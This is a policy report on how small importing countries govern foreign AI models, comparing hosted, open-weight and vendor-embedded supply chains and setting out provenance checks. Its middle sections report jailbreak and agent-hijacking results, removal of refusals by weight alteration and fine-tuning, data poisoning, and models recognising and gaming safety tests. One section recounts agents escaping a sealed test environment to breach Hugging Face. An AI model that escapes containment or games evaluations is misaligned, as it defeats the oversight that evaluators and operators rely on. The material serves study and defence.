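# Governing imported AI models in small importing economies

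## What it means for a small country to import AI models

An imported AI model is one that is used in one country but was trained by a company in another. Nearly every country is an importer in this sense. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that developers in the United States and China build most of the strongest general-purpose models, while the risks affect every country. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at any given time.

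Unlike an imported car or medicine, an imported AI model does not arrive at a port, and it may never enter the country.

### A clinic and its software

A clinic in a country of one million people might pay a software company a monthly fee for a program that writes up consultations. The program would record and transcribe a doctor's conversation with a patient, then send the text to an AI model in another country, which would return a draft note a few seconds later for the doctor to correct and sign. New Zealand has tried something similar in public hospitals. HotNews.ro's *Una dintre primele țări care mizează puternic pe AI în administrație* reports that in May 2026 the country's finance minister, Nicola Willis, cited a trial in emergency departments in which an AI transcription tool had cut the time clinicians spent on notes.

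The model is the part that composes the note. It is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes what text should come next. The result depends on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. The developer, the company that trains the model, sets these weights by running the function over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusting them to improve its predictions. Further training makes the model follow instructions and refuse some requests. Because nobody programs the model's abilities line by line, even the developer learns what it can do largely by testing it. The clinic's doctors see only the program and may not know which model it uses.

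In this case the model is hosted, meaning it runs on the supplier's servers and the clinic reaches it over the internet. The supplier can therefore change it or switch it off. If the supplier installs a newer version on Tuesday night, Wednesday's notes may come out differently, with nothing on the clinic's screen to show why.

Alternatively, the clinic can run a model on its own computers. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable computers can download and run such an open-weight model. The developer cannot switch off or repair the clinic's copy, so when someone finds a fault, the clinic, or whoever looks after its computers, has to hear about it and install a corrected version.

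Software companies often alter a model before they resell it. One way is fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples that adjusts the weights and changes the model's behaviour. The clinic's supplier might fine-tune a model on thousands of medical notes in the national language. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, recommends fine-tuned national-language models where the market leaves gaps. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, sometimes by accident, so a good test result for the original model is weaker evidence about the version the clinic uses.

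The clinic is the deployer, the local business or public body that puts the model to use. It did not train the model and may have no contract with the developer. But it chose to have software draft medical notes, and a patient who finds a mistake in one will complain to the clinic.

### What makes an importer small

A small importing economy hosts no frontier developer, brings suppliers little revenue and employs few specialist officials.

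Most countries have no frontier AI developer. Schwab and colleagues count a country as having one if a company headquartered there has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to outside estimates. By that test, even France and Canada have none, although Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada train general-purpose models. Lacking a frontier developer therefore does not distinguish Iceland from France, but the other two features do.

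The United States supplied nearly two-thirds of the 2025 sales of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, which totalled almost $4.6 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). A small country adds little to the total even if it uses Claude heavily. Anthropic's *How Australia Uses Claude* (2026) found that Australians use Claude over four times as much as expected from the country's working-age population, but Australia still made up only 1.6% of worldwide traffic on Claude.ai. A country of one million people that used the service as intensively as Australia, which has about 27 million, would supply about 0.06% of that traffic.

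Earlier figures from Anthropic put New Zealand, for example, among the top five countries for use per head. Yet when the company sampled one million conversations in February 2026, it found fewer than 100 distinct tasks from New Zealand and left the country out of one of its comparisons. These figures cover only one developer and measure traffic rather than revenue, but a supplier seems unlikely to rewrite its terms for a country that provides 0.06% of its traffic.

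*The Amplified Sovereignty Paradox* (Shareef, 2026) reports that many data-protection and digital regulators in small island states have between one and five specialist staff. Mohamed Shareef, who was chief information officer at the Maldives' national IT centre and later minister of state responsible for technology, warns that a regulator with three staff may receive a technical standard but cannot meaningfully audit a running AI system without pooled support. New Zealand and Singapore have far more people to call on than the Maldives, but their staff numbers should also be judged against the number of AI products in use and the speed at which those products change.

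The label "AI middle power" overlaps with this definition, but people use it to describe a different quality. Earlier writers applied it to the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues, who mapped the rules of twenty AI middle powers, extend the label to any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it some leverage over how others deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. Their sample includes Germany, India, Brazil and Singapore, but not New Zealand, Iceland or the Maldives. Singapore fits both labels because its market is small and its regulators are active.

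The distinction affects which advice is useful. A plan that relies on developers fearing the loss of a market, or on neighbours copying a statute, might work for Brazil, but Iceland, acting alone, would gain little from it.

### Who controls what

Five parties besides the software company have some control over the clinic's note. How much control each has depends on whether the model is hosted or downloaded.

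| Party | Hosted model | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sets capabilities and safeguards; can change or withdraw the model | Sets capabilities and safeguards at release; cannot recall copies |
| Developer's home government | Can restrict foreign access, including access already in use | Can restrict future releases; has little hold on copies already abroad |
| Cloud host | Runs the model; can suspend an account | Has no part unless the deployer rents servers |
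| Deployer | Chooses the use and who checks the output | Also chooses the version, and can fine-tune it or strip out safeguards |
| Importing state | Has legal power over the deployer and local sellers | Has the same power, and can also reach a server inside the country |

The developer has the largest share. Schwab and colleagues explain that a model acquires its capabilities in training and that every system built on the model inherits them. They give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the training data and the safety tuning, wherever the user is. Because one model serves many purposes, no single application reveals everything it can do. The clinic's program could draft sound notes for years using a model that can also help an intruder break into a hospital network, and an inspector who visited the clinic would have no way of noticing.

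The developer's home government can restrict access through export controls. The United States improvised exemptions for trusted partners around the access suspension of June 2026, and *Sovereign by necessity?* concludes from this that access terms result from diplomacy. A clinic could lose its note-writing program over a dispute unrelated to medicine.

A cloud host often runs an AI model for its developer, though many users assume the developer runs it. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts. The cloud company bills them, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* puts these sales at 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

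For the clinic, that can mean a chain of three contracts: its own with the software company, the software company's with the cloud host, and the host's with the developer. Suppose the developer promises the host 60 days' notice before it retires a model. The clinic benefits only if the other two contracts include the same promise. The host also has its own commercial interests. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that the cloud companies could favour their own AI models over Claude.

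The clinic has more say than its size suggests. It does not need the developer's consent to decide that the model will draft notes but never propose a diagnosis, that a doctor will read every draft before it enters the record, or that some patients' consultations will stay off the system.

Schwab and colleagues describe importing states as governing models built elsewhere by companies they can neither license nor tax. The claim about tax is a little too strong, since a country can put a sales tax on imported digital services. But the model is trained beyond the reach of the importing state's inspectors and, for most practical purposes, its courts. The state does have authority over the clinic, its doctors, the patient records it keeps and any software company with a local office. With the right statute, a health regulator could immediately forbid the clinic to use the program, but it could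 not make the developer retrain the model.

### New Zealand as a "smart adopter"

New Zealand's government has set out the typical importer's stance more fully than most. Until July 2025, the country was the only member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, without a published AI strategy. That month, the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment published *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In the foreword, the minister responsible, Shane Reti, says the country's strength lies in "being smart adopters" who fit the technology to local problems in farming, health care and education.

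Building a foundation model, a general model on which others build products, often costs hundreds of millions of dollars and requires huge datasets that large technology companies mostly control. This favours big economies and big firms, so MBIE advises against competing with Google or OpenAI and recommends quickly finding, adapting and deploying what they make. That advice is difficult to dispute for a country of 5.3 million people. The size of the economic benefit is less certain, because the strategy's headline estimate, that generative AI could add $76 billion to the economy by 2038, comes from Microsoft, which sells generative AI products.

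The ministry takes what it calls a light-touch approach to regulation. Existing law on privacy, consumer protection and human rights applies to AI, and the government will amend it where new risks appear. New Zealand also adopts the OECD's AI principles, which in the ministry's view require no further regulation. Businesses get separate guidance. *New Zealand created its AI Strategy and Guidance products*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes this guidance as voluntary and meant for everyone from sole traders to large firms. The guidance urges businesses to make sure a person can override the system's output in high-risk settings.

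New Zealand's strategy is mainly about increasing the use of AI. The barriers it lists are uncertainty about the law, worries over complexity and risk, poor understanding of what AI is for, and a shortage of skills. One of the surveys it draws on found that 68% of small and medium-sized firms had no plans to evaluate or invest in AI, compared with 38% of such firms in Australia that were not planning to adopt it. The strategy mentions dependence on foreigners only briefly, when discussing investment. It includes no plan for what to do if a supplier changes or withdraws a model, and no account of who has tested the models that New Zealanders are to adopt with confidence. These omissions matter more in New Zealand than they would in a country that trained its own models, because an adopter has to accept whatever capabilities and safeguards the developer provides.

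Willis has since pushed adoption further. In the speech that mentioned the hospital trial, she also announced a plan to cut some 9,000 public-sector jobs and said AI use would become a basic expectation of every public body.

The opposition Labour Party wanted a different balance and campaigned in the November 2026 election on an Office of AI, an online safety regulator with a wide mandate and closer alignment with Australian standards, according to the Otago Daily Times article *Labour pledges online safety regulator, rules for data centres*. The governing coalition finished one seat short of a majority. Until the parties agree on a new government, a caretaker administration runs the country and cannot take significant decisions on its own outside an emergency, according to *Parties to negotiate after no one wins majority in New Zealand election* (2026). The 2025 strategy remains in place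 for now.

### How much choice a small buyer has

Smart adoption requires a range of products to choose from, and Shareef, in *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels*, doubts that the smallest states have one. A small state looking for a national digital identity system may find "two credible vendors, not 20", and the contract is a negligible share of a global supplier's revenue. By then the state's data is already in a foreign cloud, and moving it would break a service that citizens depend on. Officials might want a system that they can fully audit, that creates no means of surveillance and that costs under half a million dollars, but they know before they draft the tender that nobody will offer one.

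Shareef argues that governments often have to choose between accepting the vendor's terms and limiting citizens' access to the service. In the hardest case, a minister must choose between a foreign company's proprietary cyclone-prediction model, which no one in the country can inspect, and having no early warning of cyclones. Few ministers would insist on transparency. The state keeps its legal right to govern but loses much of its practical ability to do so.

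Shareef's account draws on experience as an official, a review of 14 small-island strategies and consultations with practitioners in the Maldives, Tonga and Papua New Guinea, but the figure of two vendors is an illustration, not a count of tenders. It also concerns identity systems, and buyers of AI models have more choice. Several American and Chinese developers sell hosted models to almost anyone with a credit card, and a buyer with servers and a competent engineer can download others.

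But the imagined clinic is buying a program rather than a model. The program must work with its records system, handle the local language and accents, and come from a company willing to support a customer in a country of one million people. Two credible vendors may be about the right estimate for that purchase.

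## How vetted and unvetted supply chains differ

Suppose the clinic does find two credible vendors, each offering a program that records a consultation and drafts a note. One vendor sends the text to a frontier model in an American data centre. The other runs a model that its engineer downloaded last spring, after a stranger had altered it. In a demonstration, the doctors cannot tell the drafts apart, so the clinic learns almost nothing about this difference.

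In a vetted supply chain, a model can be traced to a named developer, has been tested before release by that developer and by outsiders, and is still monitored in use. In an unvetted supply chain, at least one of these conditions is not met, or the user cannot confirm that it is. An unvetted model may still be safe, but the user has less reason to expect that before using it.

### A hosted frontier model

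The developer chooses the training data, trains the model and tests it. Some tests measure what the model can do, such as finding flaws in software, and others measure how reliably it refuses harmful requests. Government institutes or private laboratories often get access to the strongest models before release, within limits that the developer largely sets. The clinic can read the developer's published summary, usually called a system card, but cannot see the training data or the tests that the developer left out of it.

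Next, the developer or a cloud host puts the model on its servers, where it has two layers of safeguards. Model-level safeguards are refusals trained into the weights. System-level safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers and block some of them. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, measured the capabilities of American models with the system-level safeguards off, then measured their safeguards with everything on, as the public gets them. Anyone quoting a number from such a test has to know which configuration produced it.

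Once the clinic's text reaches those servers, the supplier can look for abuse across all its customers, so it may spot a pattern that no single clinic could see. Business customers can often request a dated version of the model, which stays the same until the supplier retires it, though the supplier can still adjust the system-level safeguards around it at any time.

The clinic sees only a model name, the draft notes and a bill, so it cannot confirm that the model answering its requests is the one evaluators tested. It could send the same fifty recorded consultations every month and compare the notes, which would catch a large change in accuracy but probably miss a small one.

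### An open-weight model on a local server

GLM is a family of open-weight models from Z.ai, a Beijing company also called Zhipu. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published coding scores but, as CAISI noted, no results of its own on cyber capabilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. Two months later, Z.ai said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The amount of testing a developer does can therefore change between releases.

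The weights then go to a public repository, usually Hugging Face, an American company that hosts models and datasets for anyone to download. The repository scans files for known malicious code and displays a model card, a description the uploader writes. It does not check that the description is true or that the model is safe to use in a clinic.

Many users never run the developer's original file. A large model needs more memory than most small organisations have, so volunteers publish compressed copies that store each weight less precisely. Other people fine-tune a model for a language or a profession, merge two models, or deliberately remove the refusals. Each of these versions may behave differently from the original, and usually nobody repeats the original tests on it. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that compression had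 not damaged the model. Vendors could run the same check, but they are not required to.

At the end of this route, an engineer loads the copy onto a server in the clinic or at the vendor's office. It comes with no system-level safeguards. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists what the organisation must do for itself: control access, keep logs, monitor use, enforce its policies and carry out red-team tests (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). A clinic with one part-time technician probably won't do most of this. However, patients' words can stay in the building, and the model changes only when the clinic changes it.

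Many of the models on this route are Chinese. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) attributes about 17% of Hugging Face downloads over the year to August 2025 to Chinese developers and just under 16% to American developers. These figures are more than a year old, and the market moves quickly. They also measure downloads rather than use. An automated system may download the same file hundreds of times, while a company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it. The Chinese share can also easily miss Chinese models that people in other countries have compressed and uploaded again.

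Popularity also varies a good deal from model to model. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models grew by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. But it also found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing developer Moonshot AI, drew less than 5% as many downloads in its first month as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss had in the same period. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) urges governments to base policy on detailed knowledge of where people actually deploy these models, which few small countries have.

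### A model inside a vendor's product

The clinic will most likely buy a program whose maker does not name the model. The maker picks a model, perhaps fine-tunes it, and sells it under a product name. It may use a hosted model for hard requests and a cheap downloaded one for the rest, and it may replace either at any time. The chain of contracts is longer if a records-system company licenses the note-writing feature from a smaller firm that rents the model from another company.

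Large and sophisticated companies sell products of this kind. Anysphere, which makes the popular American programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model by fine-tuning a Chinese open-weight model, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warns that a company can adapt and rename a model and pass it into further products without any disclosure of where it came from. The committee and another US House committee investigated for seven months. They requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere and reviewed internal evaluation records, but still concluded that much of the American use of Chinese models is hard to track. A health regulator in Malé or Reykjavik could not get that information from a company in San Francisco.

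Asking a program which model it uses produces poor evidence. A vendor can instruct a model to give any name, and a model trained on another model's output sometimes gives the other model's name by mistake. The vendor's written answer is better evidence because the buyer can hold the vendor to it.

The table compares the three routes in their usual forms. "Recall" means withdrawing a faulty model from everyone who uses it. "Cut off" means stopping a user who wants to keep using the model.

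| | Hosted frontier model | Open-weight copy on a local server | Model inside a vendor's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known origin | Yes, on the supplier's word | Exact for the developer's own file; often doubtful for an altered copy | Only if the vendor discloses it |
| Outside testing | Common for the strongest models | Sometimes for the original file; rarely for the copy | Unknown until the buyer learns the model and version |
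| Safeguards in force | Trained refusals and the supplier's filters | Trained refusals, unless someone has weakened them; filters only if the deployer adds them | Depends on the underlying model and the vendor's changes |
| Monitoring | Supplier, across all customers | Deployer, or nobody | Vendor, and perhaps its own supplier |
| Fixed version | Often, until the supplier retires it; filters can change sooner | Yes, for as long as the deployer keeps it | No, unless the contract requires it |
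| Data location | Supplier's or cloud host's servers, usually abroad | Deployer's own server | Wherever the vendor sends the data |
| Ability to recall | Supplier can replace the model for everyone | None; each deployer must hear of the fault and act | Vendor can act if it hears of the fault |
| Ability to cut off | Supplier, cloud host or home government | Nobody abroad, for a copy already in hand | Vendor, or any company the vendor depends on |

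A supplier that can recall a dangerous model overnight can use the same power to cut off access to a useful one. An importer that wants protection from cut-offs has to give up some of the protection that recalls provide.

### What evaluators have found in Chinese open-weight models

The best public evidence on open-weight models comes from several CAISI evaluations. In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The evaluators gave the models plainly malicious requests, each combined with a common jailbreak (wording meant to bypass a model's refusals). DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

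They also tested agents, which are models that use tools such as email on a user's behalf. An outsider can try to hijack an agent by planting instructions in a document it will read. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow such instructions, and in the simulation some sent phishing emails or handed over users' passwords. There is little to hijack if the clinic's program only turns speech into a note, but if it also reads incoming mail and updates patient records, this is probably the most important result in the evaluation.

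In November 2025, CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions and scored how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points each answer matched. The score was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. Testing only in English would have missed most of the problem. CAISI did not test the model in Icelandic or Dhivehi, so users in Iceland and the Maldives don't know how it would score in their languages.

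Later results are more mixed. CAISI (2026) evaluated only the capabilities and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models that were about two months old, but CAISI placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Much of the difference came from tasks for which DeepSeek had not reported results, including some that are not public. Developers choose which benchmark results to publish, and published questions can end up in training data, so importers should expect a developer's own scores to overstate its model's capabilities.

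GLM-5.2's security results varied so much between tests that a reader's opinion of the model would depend on which ones they saw. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none succeeded. Attacks that an automated system tailored to the model did succeed, but they took more attempts than they had against other open-weight models. The model also refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. But when evaluators asked it to build attacks on software flaws, without saying anything openly malicious, it refused none of the ten tasks. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

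CAISI tested Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, jointly with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government evaluator. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which the model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

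GLM-5.3 is the strongest model in the series so far. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. On one benchmark, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too capable for general release, built 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits commercially if buyers distrust open weights.

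### Can an importer trust a rival's tests?

CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which promotes American industry. When it published its DeepSeek results, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that American AI "dominates" and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." In a small importing economy, practically all AI is foreign, including the American models Lutnick was recommending. The government's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to assess "adversary" systems, but CAISI has no matching task to look for American political bias on behalf of importing countries such as the Maldives. The Decoder suspects a political agenda, pointing out that CAISI's charts show Chinese models falling further behind, while an independent index from the testing company Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap.

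This is a good reason to discount the press releases, but a weaker reason to discount the measurements. CAISI chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before it saw the results, and it published findings that favour Chinese products. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models. UK AISI ran its own tests on GLM-5.2 and, like CAISI, found it similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks. Britain is an American ally, so UK AISI's agreement is not fully independent, but Britain has a smaller AI industry to promote. Because the weights are public, an evaluator in Singapore or Beijing can download them and repeat at least the tests that use public benchmarks.

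For the safeguard tests on GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the American hosted models with their system-level filters and the Chinese models without any, because a deployer who downloads the Chinese models would get none. The comparison fairly reflects the choice between renting an American model and downloading a Chinese one, but it provides little evidence about whether Chinese developers train refusals worse than American ones do. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own hosted service, and it warns that the results there could differ, especially on security and safeguards.

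All of these tests are also weakened by models' increasing ability to recognise when they are being tested, since models may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American models. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro's written reasoning described the test scenario as probably fictional. A good result for a model from either country is therefore weaker evidence than it was a year ago.

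### Altered copies and tampered files

All the results above concern the file that the developer released, except the 100% figure for GLM-5.3, which came from a copy whose weights Anthropic's researchers had altered to weaken its refusals. Anyone who downloads the model can do the same. Kumari reports that the alteration cut the refusal rate from above 90% to about 2% and 3% on two of three sets of harmful requests, while leaving the model's scientific ability broadly unchanged. Other people published altered copies within days of the release. The House Committee on Homeland Security puts the cost of removing the safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing. CAISI describes its own safeguard results as a lower bound because its evaluators only used prompts to try to get past the models' refusals.

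Fine-tuning also weakens refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, and undid most of its refusals with ten harmful examples, at a cost of under 20 cents. Harmless training data also weakened refusals, though less severely, which is more worrying for an ordinary vendor. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and suppliers now screen the data that customers send for fine-tuning, but a screen for harmful examples would let ordinary medical notes through.

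Lost refusals may matter little to the clinic's patients, since no doctor will ask the note-writing program for help with dangerous tasks such as attacking a power station. The danger is mainly to other people, if an intruder or a bored employee gets access to the server. A clinic should worry more that whoever altered the copy also made it less accurate, for example on drug names in the local language.

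A tampered model can also attack the computer that loads it. Some older model file formats can contain code that runs as soon as the file is loaded. The security company JFrog reported in 2024 that it had found about a hundred models on Hugging Face with harmful code of this kind, and a year later another firm, ReversingLabs, found two that the site's scanner had failed to flag. A hundred is a tiny share of the models on the site, and deployers can easily avoid the problem by refusing the older formats and using newer ones, which store only numbers and a little descriptive text.

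Data poisoning is much harder to detect. An attacker plants documents where a developer is likely to collect training text, so that the finished model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the poisoning, because the evaluator would have to stumble on the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred planted documents were enough to poison every size of model they trained, even though the larger models were trained on more text. Their trigger made the models produce gibberish, and the largest model was far smaller than a frontier model, so it is uncertain how well subtler attacks would work at full scale. Poisoning can affect both hosted and downloaded models.

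### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the repository that many open-weight models pass through. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills internally, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. It later found that the agents had escaped by using a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. In the same investigation, OpenAI found earlier warning signs. In May, agents had used Artifactory to communicate with one another in unexpected ways, and in early July they had compromised it and caused an outage.

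The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July. The agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026), but the rest gradually got them in. Hugging Face noticed the attack because it uses AI models to sort its security alerts, and several alerts together pointed to a break-in, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). When the company disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had reported it to the police but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as responsible five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

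Dubach (2026) reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and some of Hugging Face's own source code repositories. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets, and it has since closed the openings, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. Hugging Face also found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped, but Dubach cautions that this does not show the agents were unable to make one.

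The episode was a near miss for importers. As far as anyone knows, nobody who downloaded a model that week got a bad file. But a deployer in Iceland who trusted a file because it came from Hugging Face would have been relying on the repository's security during the four days when intruders were inside it. The deployer would have learned of the intrusion three days after it ended. A deployer who had a copy from June, with a record of exactly what it contained, could have kept working without worrying about the intrusion.

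### What provenance checks can prove

That record can be as simple as a file hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash under modern formulas. The clinic's technician can compute the hash of a downloaded model and compare it with the one the developer published, which takes minutes and is free. If the two match, the clinic has the developer's file.

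A matching hash proves only that two files are the same. If the developer's original was poisoned, a matching copy at the clinic is poisoned too. An intruder who can replace a model on a website can probably also replace the hash displayed beside it, so the technician should get the hash from somewhere else, such as the developer's own site, or compare the file with one saved earlier.

A digital signature addresses part of this problem. The developer signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. An intruder who swapped the model in the repository could not sign the replacement as the developer. However, anyone who steals the key can sign as the developer, and a valid signature doesn't show that a model is good, since a careless developer can sign a bad one. Any change to the file also invalidates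 the signature, so once a volunteer compresses the model, the clinic has either the volunteer's signature or none. Free tools for signing models exist, but many models on public repositories are unsigned.

A list of components, often called an AI bill of materials, is useful when a product's underlying model is hidden. It names the model and version, the software libraries and sometimes the datasets used for fine-tuning. When someone announces a fault in a particular model, a hospital with these lists can find out in an afternoon which of its products contain it, instead of writing to every vendor and waiting for replies. However, a vendor can leave something out or forget to update the list after switching models, and the buyer can rarely check. The buyer therefore has to rely on the vendor's signature and whatever the contract provides if the list is false.

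A record of descent traces a model back through its alterations, showing, for example, that a copy is a compressed version of a fine-tune of a particular original. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the parent model, but doing so is largely voluntary. An outsider can sometimes check the claim. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so an engineer who has both files can compare them and show that one very probably came from the other. With a hosted product, the engineer can compare only the answers, which are weaker evidence. Neither method can settle whether a model was trained on another model's output. The House Committee on Homeland Security reports that major Chinese developers used false accounts to collect the output of American models and copy their abilities. A model trained this way may behave like the American one but share none of its weights.

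If a clinic knows which models its own model was derived from, it can work out which tests might be relevant and which faults the model might have inherited. It can't determine from that alone whether the last person to alter the model did it well.

These checks are of little use for a hosted model because the user never has the file. A clinic that rents a frontier model gets far more testing and monitoring than it would with a downloaded model, but it has to trust the supplier about which model it is using. If the clinic downloads a model instead, it can know exactly which file it has, though it may know very little about how the model behaves.

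### The same model in two settings

The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a supply chain that most people would call vetted. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. OpenAI, a well-known developer, had trained both models and was testing them at the time, yet it did not say publicly that they were responsible until after Hugging Face's announcement. Vetting had made a surprise less likely but had not ruled it out, and outside evaluations also have limits. The incident does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol is unfit to draft medical notes. Dubach stresses that the agents' tools, permissions, network paths and time all shaped what happened. A clinic's program that can only return text has none of these.

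Downloaded models can also be vetted much better than their reputation suggests. Suppose a vendor takes Z.ai's own release of GLM-5.2, in the compressed version that CAISI tested. The vendor confirms the hash, installs the model on a server with no internet connection and tries it on 300 consultations in the national language, with two local doctors marking the results. The clinic then has a model from a named developer, published outside tests of the same file and local evidence on the actual task, and it reviews the model's logs every month. Because the server is offline, nobody can change the model remotely and it cannot send patients' data abroad. The weak refusals that CAISI found also matter less, because only the note-writing program can reach the model. The model could still contain a hidden trigger, and if someone discovers a serious fault, the clinic must hear of it and replace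 the model itself. Even so, this clinic knows more about its software than one that pays for a program built on an unnamed American model.

The same vendor could lose most of these advantages in a week without changing the brand. It might fine-tune the model on new notes and skip the tests, or switch to Z.ai's hosted service to save on hardware. In either case, CAISI's results and the local doctors' marks would no longer describe what the clinic was using. The vendor might also connect the program to the clinic's email, and resistance to hijacking, previously a side issue, would become the main one.

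Vetting is a matter of degree and applies to a particular version of a model in a particular setting. Categories such as "American", "Chinese", "OpenAI" and "open-weight" are too broad to approve or reject on safety grounds, although a government may have other reasons for banning particular models. An approval that a clinic or a health ministry could rely on would specify the dated version or the file's hash, any alterations, the server the model runs on, the data and tools it can reach, and the most recent tests of that combination. The approval would lapse when any of these changed.

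## Reasons to govern imported models whatever one thinks of catastrophic risk

Approving AI systems one version and one setting at a time takes staff and money, and a finance minister will want to know what the country gets in return. One common answer is that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or the loss of human control over AI systems. Informed people put the chance of that anywhere from almost nothing to worse than one in ten, and a small government is in no position to settle the matter. But there is also a case for governing imported models that holds at any probability, including zero. It has five premises:

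1. Local deployers already owe legal duties to the people their AI systems affect.
2. Deployers cannot judge a foreign model well enough to be sure of meeting those duties.
3. Evaluators abroad rarely test models in small languages, against local law or on local minorities.
4. People whom a model injures can seldom reach its developer in court.
5. AI agents can harm people who never chose to use them.

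If all five hold, someone inside the country has to find out how imported models behave there, and neither the seller nor the buyer has both the means and the motive to do it. Whether a particular rule is worth having still depends on its cost.

### Deployers already answer for the model

In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a bereaved customer, Jake Moffatt, that the airline would refund part of a fare if Moffatt applied after travelling. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

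New Zealand law would probably produce a similar result. The Fair Trading Act forbids misleading conduct in trade, even if unintentional. Under the Privacy Act, a clinic generally stays responsible for patient records that a foreign company processes on its behalf. The Human Rights Act can apply to a practice that disadvantages an ethnic group, even unintentionally.

Some people conclude that a country needs nothing more. When the Labour Party proposed new AI bodies in September 2026, David Seymour, the minister for regulation and leader of the ACT party, replied that AI was already being regulated. *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (FutureFive, 2026) reports that he pointed to guidance the Ministry for Regulation had sent to every government department. There is a good argument for this view, since general duties do not go out of date when the technology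 changes, whereas a statutory definition of AI may. Courts and lawyers also know these duties already, and they require no new legislation.

Seymour is largely right about the duties. But a clinic that owes its patients an accurate record may still have no way of knowing which notes are wrong, and a larger penalty would not help it find them. Guidance for government departments does not help a private clinic much either. Netsafe, which Seymour named as the existing online safety regulator, is a non-profit organisation that tries to resolve complaints and cannot fine anyone.

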